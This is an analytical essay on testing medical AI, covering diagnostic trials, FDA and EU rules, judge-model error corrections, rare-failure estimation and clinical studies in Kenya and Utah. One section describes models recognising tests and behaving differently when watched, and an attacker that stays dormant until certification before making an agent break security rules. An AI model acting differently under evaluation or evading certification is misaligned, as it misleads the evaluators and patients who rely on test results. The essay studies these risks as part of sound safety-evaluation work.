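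| True sensitivity | Patients with the disease | People to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 250 |
| 90% | 280 | 1,200 |
| 87.2% | 1,560 | 6,600 |

A system only slightly better than the threshold therefore needs a much larger trial than the one for IDx-DR.

Later studies have kept the same basic design. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that in 2023 the developer of IDx-DR tested a newer version with a cheaper handheld camera at eight primary care sites. The FDA advised on the endpoints and statistics. The new camera took one picture of each eye instead of two and covered less of the retina, so the developer could not assume that the old sensitivity figure still applied. The developer paid for the study and registered its plan on 29 March, 26 days after enrolment began. Registering the plan before enrolling the first patient would have better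 protected against choosing the analysis after seeing some results.

*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of a rival system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. The maker is again among the institutions behind the work. Independent trials would be stronger evidence, although company involvement doesn't make these results wrong.

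### Harms too rare for the trial

A trial of this size measures common errors well. A system that misses one in eight patients with the disease will miss about 25 out of 198, which is enough for a useful estimate. Errors that affect one patient in thousands may not appear at all.

Suppose a software fault attaches one patient's result to another patient's record once in 1,000 examinations. In a trial with 900 participants, there is a 41% chance that this error never occurs. Even then, the trial can show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below one in 300, which would allow more than 3,000 misfiled results in a million examinations.

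Sensitivity also counts every missed patient equally. Suppose 20 of the 198 patients had an advanced form of the disease that could soon blind them, and the system detected all 20. The trial still could not rule out, at 95% confidence, that the system misses up to 14% of such patients. The maker could enrol more patients with advanced disease, or collect old images of advanced cases and test the system on them separately. It would then need to weight the results by how common such cases are among real patients.

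The same problem affects smaller groups of patients. If 57 of the patients with the disease belonged to one ethnic group, the interval for the system's sensitivity in that group would extend about nine percentage points on either side of the result. The system could be noticeably worse for that group without the trial revealing it.

A diagnostic device needs both statistical and adversarial testing. A clinical trial can measure how often the device misses the disease, while testers can deliberately search for failures caused by swapped records, unusual eyes and images from a dirty lens. The trial's thresholds apply only to the miss rate.

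### Updating a model after clearance

A trial result describes the version tested, but developers often want to retrain a model on new data. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve or clear a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes. Changes that follow the plan do not need a new submission. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements and to say how the maker will notify people if the updated device does not work as intended.

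According to Yoo (2025) in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, the FDA issued its first guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for AI on 4 December 2024 and the final version on 18 August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their expected benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

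For the eye-screening system, a plan might let the maker retrain the model on images from another camera, as long as sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above 85%. The plan would not cover extending the system to another disease.

Fixing the test in advance prevents a maker from choosing an easier one after seeing the results. But the test set becomes less reliable if the maker keeps using it to choose between versions. With images from 198 patients with the disease, the generalisation formula in the previous section adds a margin of 8.7 percentage points to the measured miss rate of a single finished model. If the maker tries 20 versions and keeps the best, the margin grows to 12.3 points. Testing each important update on new patients would avoid this.

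A plan also needs to compare each update with the original version. If the plan allows each update to be two points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could reduce sensitivity by ten points without breaking the rule.

### Why reports from users miss failures

After a device goes on sale, American makers must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, along with repairs and recalls made to reduce a risk to health. Morgan Lewis notes that a security update can also trigger these duties.

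Such reports can reveal a fault that nobody anticipated, but they are a poor way to measure a failure rate. When the Therac-25 accidents began, American hospitals had no legal duty to report them. Leveson and Turner cite a government study that found the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, so that figure may no longer apply. But staff still have to notice a failure, connect it to the device and take the time to report it.

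Fresenius Kabi's figures for the Ivenix pump are a minimum, because two reported injuries could mean two actual injuries or 200. Like most fault records, the reports also lack usage figures, so even a complete count would not give a failure rate.

Missed diagnoses are especially easy to overlook because the patient goes home with a normal result. Suppose 100,000 people use an eye-screening system with the sensitivity measured in the IDx-DR trial, and 23.8% of them have the disease. The system would miss about 3,000 patients. If a new camera reduced its sensitivity to 80%, it would miss about 4,800. The additional patients may not notice any damage for years, and their doctors may not connect it with the screening.

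An audit can detect the change much sooner. Among people the system clears, the share who have the disease would rise from 4.2% to 6.4%. If specialists re-examined about 600 of these people, chosen at random, they would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the rise at 95% confidence. This costs money and takes up specialists' time, but it measures what the regulator wants to know, whereas user reports are mostly limited to what users notice.

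### Rules still in preparation

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that covers their whole life, from design to monitoring after sale. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the 67-page document deals with risk, data and the user interface, and gives examples of what to submit. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described it as a draft in May 2026, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. The FDA has placed the final version on its agenda's B-list, which is for lower-priority guidance. Makers can use the draft to see what reviewers may ask for, but they can't treat it as settled policy.

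The European Union's AI Act treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk, which brings requirements for risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported to be in force on 29 July, delayed these requirements by a year for medical devices. They now apply from 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms.

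Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* attributes the delay to missing technical standards, guidance and arrangements for assessing products. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device makers, wanted the requirements to apply only through existing medical-device law, but medical devices did not get the exemption that industrial AI received. The European Commission can limit requirements that duplicate existing law, so makers do not yet know exactly what extra evidence they will need in 2028. Until then, European regulators will judge AI devices mainly under the same medical-device rules as other software.

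## What generative models change about both kinds of testing

An eye-screening system takes one kind of photograph and gives one of a few results. A chatbot for patients accepts any text, can answer the same text differently each time, and may run on a new model next month. These differences all make the chatbot's failure rate harder to estimate, but some of them don't make its failures harder to find.

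### Inputs without a stable profile

Nobody can write down the probability of every question a patient might ask, so the nearest thing to an operational profile is a log of past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such logs to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI draws conversations at random from the current model's traffic, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model labels the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies with each label is the forecast rate for that misbehaviour.

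The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. The sample left out conversations from business accounts, through other companies' software or with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover a hospital that uses the model through its own software.

Even a good log goes out of date. For the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more while one model was in service than it did from one model to the next, though changes to the hidden instructions may explain part of this. Outside testers can't see the logs. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

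The lack of an operational profile matters less for adversarial testing, but ordinary conversations can reveal failures nobody thought to look for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI ran an automated audit of simulated conversations after the release, which would have caught this behavior if it had been run beforehand.

### Answers that vary

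Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a good answer on Monday can get a dangerous one on Tuesday. Each prompt t then has its own failure probability r(t), and the failure probability per use becomes

θ = Σ Q(t) r(t), summed over every prompt.

An operational test still works if testers draw a new prompt each time and take one answer, using the same settings as users. Adversarial testing changes more, because a prompt that gets a safe answer once can get a harmful one on another try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

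A judge model classified answers as harmful or harmless. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests, even if the tested model never gave a harmful answer. Judge errors may therefore account for much of the rise.

Randomness also makes repairs harder to check. If a prompt fails once in 100 answers, a developer needs about 300 answers without a failure, instead of one, to show at 95% confidence that a change has lowered that rate. Repeating every prompt that many times is impractical. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to choose which prompts to repeat on a fixed budget, using the first few answers and what the prompts have in common.

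### Why repeated questions widen the error bars

Repeating prompts adds less to an estimate than the number of answers suggests. Suppose testers ask 200 questions ten times each, and 10% of the 2,000 answers are wrong. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be 1.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. But a model that gets a question wrong once is more likely to get it wrong again. With m answers to each question and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same question, the margin grows by a factor of

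√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 2.3 and the margin is 3.1 points. Asking each question 100 times would reduce the margin only to 3.0, while asking 2,000 different questions once each would reduce it to 1.3. The same problem arises when many questions concern one patient or one document. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, cites work by Miller showing that the correct standard errors can be more than three times those testers usually report.

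When failures cluster, finding one helps a tester find others. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. In a problem about coloured balls, 82% of the failures of a small model, gpt-oss-20b, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

### When the judge is wrong

People can't read a million answers, so testers usually give the job to a judge model. Suppose a chatbot makes a severe error once in 10,000 answers, and the judge misses 20% of severe errors and wrongly flags 1% of good answers. A million answers then divide up like this:

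| | Severe errors | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 80 | 9,999 | 10,079 |
| Judge passes | 20 | 989,901 | 989,921 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The judge flags about 10,080 answers, but only 80 of those flags are correct. Counting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate of 1%, which is 100 times too high, even though the judge misses 20 severe errors.

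Doctors can discard the false alarms by reviewing every flagged answer, which takes about 336 hours at two minutes each and leaves 80 confirmed errors for developers to repair. The 20 missed errors are among almost 990,000 answers that nobody has read. If the doctors also read 10,000 of those at random, they have an 18% chance of finding at least one error. If they find none, they can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 300 errors were missed.

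Testers can estimate how many severe errors the judge missed without finding each one. If the judge catches a share s of severe errors and 80 are confirmed, the estimated total is 80/s, or 100 if s is 80%. To measure s, testers need a set of known severe errors, perhaps from red teaming. If the judge catches 40 out of 50, the 95% interval for s runs from about 67% to 89%, which puts the total between 90 and 119 before allowing for chance variation in the 80. The estimate also assumes that the known errors are as easy to spot as the unknown ones. If the chatbot and the judge both learned the same outdated dose, the judge may pass every answer that contains it, and no doctor will see those answers.

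Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that doesn't require anyone to review the flagged answers. It comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is with an imperfect test. Let p be the share of answers that the judge flags, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The corrected failure rate is

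θ̂ = (p − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (0.010079 − 0.01) / 0.79, or one in 10,000, which is exactly right. The variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ̂)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ̂² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of answers judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of good and bad answers that people labelled to measure f and s.

The correction works well for common errors. If 20% of answers are wrong, 1,000 judged answers and 400 labelled ones (200 good and 200 bad) give a margin of about 3.5 percentage points. But it fails when a severe error occurs only once in 10,000 answers. A million answers would contain about 100 severe errors, and the number of false alarms varies by about that much by chance. Even if testers know f and s exactly, the standard error is 1.3 in 10,000, which is larger than the error rate itself. If they estimate f from 10,000 labelled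 good answers, the standard error is about 13 in 10,000. Reviewing the flagged answers is much more work, but it removes the false alarms instead of subtracting an estimate of them.

An alternative, prediction-powered inference, starts from the error rate in a random sample that people have labelled. It then adjusts that rate by the difference between the judge's results on the whole test and on the sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in large samples, this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues reply that such methods can be biased if the labelled answers come from a different mix of questions than the whole test. Neither method solves the problem of rare errors, since 1,000 random answers from this chatbot have only about a 10% chance of including a severe error.

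### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the general problem. Given a model M, a distribution of inputs D and a property C of the output, they want to estimate

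P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

when this probability is too small for random sampling.

Their test used models with one, two and four layers, which always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). They looked for particular tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

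Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling, which has to find inputs that trigger the rare token. Another needs no such input. It records the model's internal activations, the numbers from which the model computes its output, just before the final step. It splits the activations for each of n inputs into two parts, a and b, and combines every a with every b. If S is the set of activations that produce the rare token, the estimate is

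(number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ is in S) / n²

With 65,000 runs, this gives about 4 billion combinations, but the estimate is reliable only if the two parts are independent. All these methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero, while recombining activations tended to overestimate it. They applied multilevel splitting to the activations instead. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate, which a safety regulator would usually prefer. But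 all these results concern a single token from a tiny model, and a dangerous medical answer may take several sentences.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measure r(t) for a sample of prompts and extrapolate from the worst ones. Let R(n) be the failure probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. They found that −log R(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold:

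log(−log R(n)) ≈ c − k log n

The fit for c and k uses the ten highest probabilities in the sample. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure rate of at least one in a million answers, and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least one in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ R has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third each time the prompts become ten times rarer, one prompt in 10,000 will have a failure rate of at least one in about 460 answers, and one in 100,000 a rate of at least one in about 60.

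Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. That is accurate enough to warn a developer but too coarse for a certification limit. The researchers also assumed that later prompts would come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

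Newer methods need fewer runs. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling much as Yang and colleagues did, but they make harmful answers common by adding a vector to the model's activations instead of changing its weights. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to produce matching estimates, but it requires access to the model's weights.

Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to the prompts. They learn which names and numbers cause failures and use those more often, and they needed up to 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling for the same precision. Arithmetic suits this method because every problem has a known answer, so the oracle is rarely wrong.

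In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model's output will be excessively long, using only the model's answers. They turn random numbers into prompts using another model's vocabulary, then use splitting to move towards prompts that produce longer and longer answers. They could make an estimate with as few as 200 runs, and they tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way. The probability applies to their artificial prompts, and they warn against reading it as the rate that users will see.

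### Frequent updates

Every new version needs a new estimate, which for a limit of one severe error in 10,000 answers means another 30,000 clean answers.

Simulated deployment makes retesting easier because it reuses existing conversations. When a misbehaviour rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between OpenAI's releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For prohibited content, the simulation was right 92% of the time. A set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before was right only 54% of the time, little better than chance, though such prompts are useful for finding failures.

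For GPT-5.4, the forecasts of the rates themselves were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases of the calculator behaviour per 100,000 conversations, while the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

An update can also change the judge's error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. For one judge, s − f was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Applying the same correction to both models could make the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence. In the chatbot example, suppose a new version writes longer answers and the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.1%. If testers keep using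 the old figure, the corrected estimate will be about 14 severe errors in 10,000 answers, although the true rate is still one in 10,000.

### Users who adapt

People change what they ask once they learn what a model can do. If patients find that a chatbot explains hospital letters well, they may start asking it about drug doses, and errors may become more common even though the model hasn't changed. Williams and colleagues say their forecasts hold only for the traffic they sampled, and their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do.

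Users who want a forbidden answer also reword their requests. Angell and colleagues used another model to write 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request, none meant to trick the model under test. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A search that tries only one wording can miss such a failure, and an estimate based on first attempts understates how likely a persistent user is to get a harmful answer.

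### Models that recognise a test

Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The copies correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests and wrongly labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made many tests recognizable.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it fails once in 10,000 answers when it recognises a test and once in 1,000 otherwise. If it recognises 99% of test prompts and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests, testers will see about 1.1 failures in 10,000 answers and users about 9.6. A larger test of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around the testers' rate, but wouldn't bring that rate closer to the users' rate.

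In tests for scheming and cheating, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people were overseeing it in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Simulated deployment was much closer, within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures of test awareness. Tests of AI agents also need realistic tool responses. OpenAI had one model imitate these responses and a second model judge which run was real. At first the second model mistook the imitation for the real run 11.6% of the time. Giving the first model the original conversation, the code and records of past tool responses raised this to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

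A generative model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Any failure that an adversarial search finds still counts, but a search that finds none is weaker evidence of safety when its prompts look unlike ordinary use, as adversarial prompts often do.

### An attacker who waits

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, works out the worst case. The attacker could be an outsider who controls the messages or web pages that an AI agent reads, so the model itself need not be deceptive. The argument has four premises:

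- Until certification, the attacker stays inactive, and everything the assessor can observe has the same probabilities as in a system without an attacker.
- The attacker can tell when the assessor has certified the system.
- The assessor cannot withdraw the certificate and does not inspect later use.
- The attacker still has access after certification.

Under these conditions, no statistical test can distinguish the two systems, however long it runs. If it certifies a system without an attacker with probability at least 1 − γ, it certifies the other just as often. Let v be the failure probability during an attack and p the probability without one. Over H later uses, the expected number of extra failures is at least

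H(v − p)(1 − γ)

Suppose a test certifies 95% of sound systems, and an attack raises the failure probability outside the test from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Over a million uses, the attacker can expect to cause about 9,400 extra failures. A stricter test reduces this number only if it also rejects more sound systems. The test's confidence bound is still correct for behaviour during the test.

Singh tried such attacks on an AI agent doing simulated banking tasks. After certification, the agent violated a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks under attack and in none of 191 without an attack. Hiding the certification date gave limited protection. A language model acting as the attacker received only unreliable hints about whether the assessment was over, but on average it estimated a 7% chance of this during the assessment and a 74% chance afterwards.

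Monitoring after release removes the third premise. Singh's monitor compares the number of failures with the permitted rate, and permanently stops the system when the evidence that the system exceeds this rate reaches a set level. In 48 runs of 24 banking tasks, it reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per run, even though the attacker knew the stopping rule and could see the monitor's current reading. It stopped 45 of the 48 runs and roughly halved the number of tasks completed, so part of the reduction came from the system doing less work. It raised no alarms in 48 runs without an attack.

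In the example of a million uses, where the monitor has a 5% chance of ever stopping a sound system, it would usually stop the attack after two or three failures. An attacker who struck less often could cause more failures before the alarm. Singh's guarantee, which covers every possible strategy, allows about 35,000 excess failures here, which is too loose to be useful.

The monitor also requires a way to identify which answers are failures. The judge in the chatbot example wrongly flags 1% of good answers, so if its flags went straight to the monitor, the monitor would usually shut down a sound chatbot after two or three false alarms. Doctors would have to confirm each failure first, and the chatbot would keep answering patients while they did.

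## Evidence on generative AI in clinical use

Some researchers test medical AI by trying to make chatbots give bad advice. Others measure how often errors occur in realistic cases or in clinics. Both report percentages, but the percentage of trick questions that produce bad advice doesn't measure the same thing as the percentage of patient visits with errors. What counts as a "failure" also varies, from a biased phrase to a dangerous dose.

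### Clinicians looking for bad answers

For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students and engineers to look for medical tasks that ChatGPT does badly. They gave 376 prompts to four versions of the chatbot, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and six medically trained reviewers checked the answers.

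Of the 1,504 answers, 303 (20.1%) were inappropriate: 156 contained factual errors, 101 showed bias, 71 gave advice that could harm a patient and 31 breached privacy. Some answers had more than one of these problems. GPT-3.5 gave a doctor a due date of around 30 November for a patient whose last period began on 1 September, when the correct date is about 8 June. GPT-4 wrote a letter telling a man that he had brain cancer, although the doctor had said the letter would be left in the lobby of the man's workplace.

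The participants were looking for faults, so the 20.1% is not a failure rate for ordinary use. Weighting the results by how often doctors use a chatbot for each task would not correct for this. The share of bad answers ranged from 16.1% for treatment plans to 23.9% for fact checking, so any weighted average would fall between those figures. Nobody knows how much harder the prompts were than a doctor's usual questions about the same task.

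GPT-3.5, the oldest version, answered 279 prompts appropriately, but 81 of these got an inappropriate answer from at least one newer version. Chance may explain part of this, since each version answered each prompt only once.

Automated red teaming can broaden testing. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reports that most academic and industrial laboratories can afford continuous red teaming, so developers could repeat it after every update. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) criticises earlier efforts for covering isolated topics or using small sets of prompts, and offers a broader set of tests.

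### Severe errors in specialist consultations

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, NOHARM, based on real questions rather than trick ones. It draws on 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice. Physicians selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details to protect patients' privacy. Specialists approved ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice.

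Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. A system makes a severe error if it recommends an action that all three rated as severely harmful, or leaves out an action whose omission all three rated as severely harmful. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a dangerous reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised her doctor to cancel the next dose and refer her to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next dose more slowly, with extra drugs.

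In results updated in 2026, 20 language models and four clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools, which look up medical references before answering, did best. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

Wu and colleagues warn against reading these figures as rates of harm to real patients. The physicians chose cases for their detail and clinical significance, and real patients are not divided equally among ten specialties, as the cases were. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. A doctor might also order a missing test before its omission caused any harm.

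The benchmark is also too small to measure rare errors. It has 1,100 items, including variants, but errors on variants of the same case tend to occur together, with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. By the earlier formula for repeated questions, 1,100 answers provide only as much information as about 116 to 183 independent ones. With 116 independent answers, a measured error rate of 2.9% has a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 8%.

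The grader is fairly reliable. Its agreement with physicians scored 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while physicians' agreement with one another scored 0.78. By contrast, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which language models scoring answers agreed hardly better than chance, at 0.042 on a similar scale. The task may explain the difference, since deciding whether an answer includes a particular blood test is easier than rating the harm of the whole answer on a numerical scale. *No-Harm-Jury* used a panel of models to perform 99,715 scoring operations on 2,849 answers, about 35 per answer, but the extra scores don't correct any errors the models share.

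Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote treatment plans for NOHARM cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but physicians often left out good suggestions from the model and still scored below many AI systems working alone. The study assessed written plans and did not measure patient outcomes.

### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the medical record as the clinician fills it in. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician may ignore, and red for a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

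Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. Independent physicians, who did not know which visits had used it, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. After a one-month introduction, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors of every kind:

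| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. Together with the 12.7% reduction, this implies that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Most of these errors did not cause serious harm, since only about 4% of the patients reached by phone eight days later said they were not feeling better. That share was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

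The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with agreement scores of only 0.22 to 0.29. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and helped analyse it.

A larger test of patient outcomes followed in a randomised trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which *Nature Medicine* accepted in June 2026. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

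Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer reversed the direction of the result. The adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because the trial randomised clinicians instead of patients, the two groups had different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, for example, 585 patients were in the control group and 90 in the AI group. The trial therefore does not establish whether the tool prevents treatment failures, though the experts judged clinicians' notes and treatment plans to be better with it.

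The trial also had experts check the AI's advice in 1,000 red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 as unsafe and inappropriate. The last group is 1.1% of the red alerts reviewed, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 2.0%. This failure rate is per red alert, not per patient, and excludes visits in which the tool should have shown red but didn't.

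### How rare a harm the studies could exclude

Independent reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool. Korom and colleagues found no case among 12 patient safety reports in which the tool's advice caused harm. Before either study, Penda had checked 100 randomly chosen cases from an earlier version. One case lacked enough information to assess, and none of the outputs in the other 99 was unsafe.

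The formula for failure-free testing gives the highest harm rate compatible with such results at 95% confidence. The table also shows this limit if reviewers recognise only one harm in ten. The NOHARM row is for a hypothetical system that made no severe errors.

| Evidence | Independent results without a harm | Harm rate below, if reviewers catch every harm | Harm rate below, if they catch one in ten |
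|---|---|---|---|
| Penda's early check | 99 outputs | 1 in 33 | 1 in 3 |
| NOHARM, all answers clean | 116 to 183 answers | 1 in 39 to 1 in 61 | 1 in 4 to 1 in 6 |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 4,693 patients | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 160 |
| Korom and colleagues | 20,589 visits with the tool | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 690 |

The table has no row for the ChatGPT red teaming because the prompts were not a sample of ordinary use. Even 1,504 good answers would therefore not have established an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use.

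The limits for the two Kenyan studies assume that visits are independent. If harm depends mainly on how a clinician uses the tool, the number of clinicians in the trial's AI group (52) matters more than the number of patients (4,693). In the extreme case, where each clinician counts as one test, the limit is about 6%. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool "was safe", which is reasonable for common harms but too strong for rare ones.

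Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so a harm rate of one in 6,900 would mean 58 harmed patients a year. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, Penda would need 300,000 visits without a harm, which is about nine months of normal operation. Finding people to check the visits is therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of visits needed.

The studies also define harm differently. In three of the safety reports, including one about a drug unsafe in early pregnancy, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer alternative. Korom and colleagues did not count these as harm caused by the tool, whereas NOHARM counts a missing recommendation as an error and found that most of the severe errors were of this kind. Both choices are defensible. If a clinician would have prescribed the drug anyway, a missing warning leaves the patient no worse off. But if she has come to treat a green light as approval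 and stopped checking for herself, the missing warning can cause harm. A regulator who overlooks this difference could conclude that AI Consult is far safer than the systems in NOHARM, when the results may differ only because the studies counted different events.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) describes the pilot as the first in the United States to authorise autonomous AI renewals. The pilot covers only drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) sets a term of 12 months.

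Physicians review fewer renewals in advance as the pilot proceeds. According to Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits, a physician reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes advance review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by checks on a random 10%.

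If physicians find no dangerous renewal among 250 patients, Utah can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.2% of all renewals are dangerous. But if only ten of those patients take a particular class of drug, the upper limit for that class is about 26%. Reviewing 250 renewals in every class, and finding none dangerous, would lower the limit for each class to 1.2%.

Checking 10% of later renewals would give a better estimate over time but would protect few patients directly. Suppose the AI makes 10,000 renewals and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Reviewers would see about one of the ten dangerous renewals, and would have a 35% chance of seeing none.

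Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In about 6.5% of all cases, the AI would therefore have renewed a prescription that the physician would not have. Many of these disagreements may be harmless, for example if the physician only wanted a recent blood test first.

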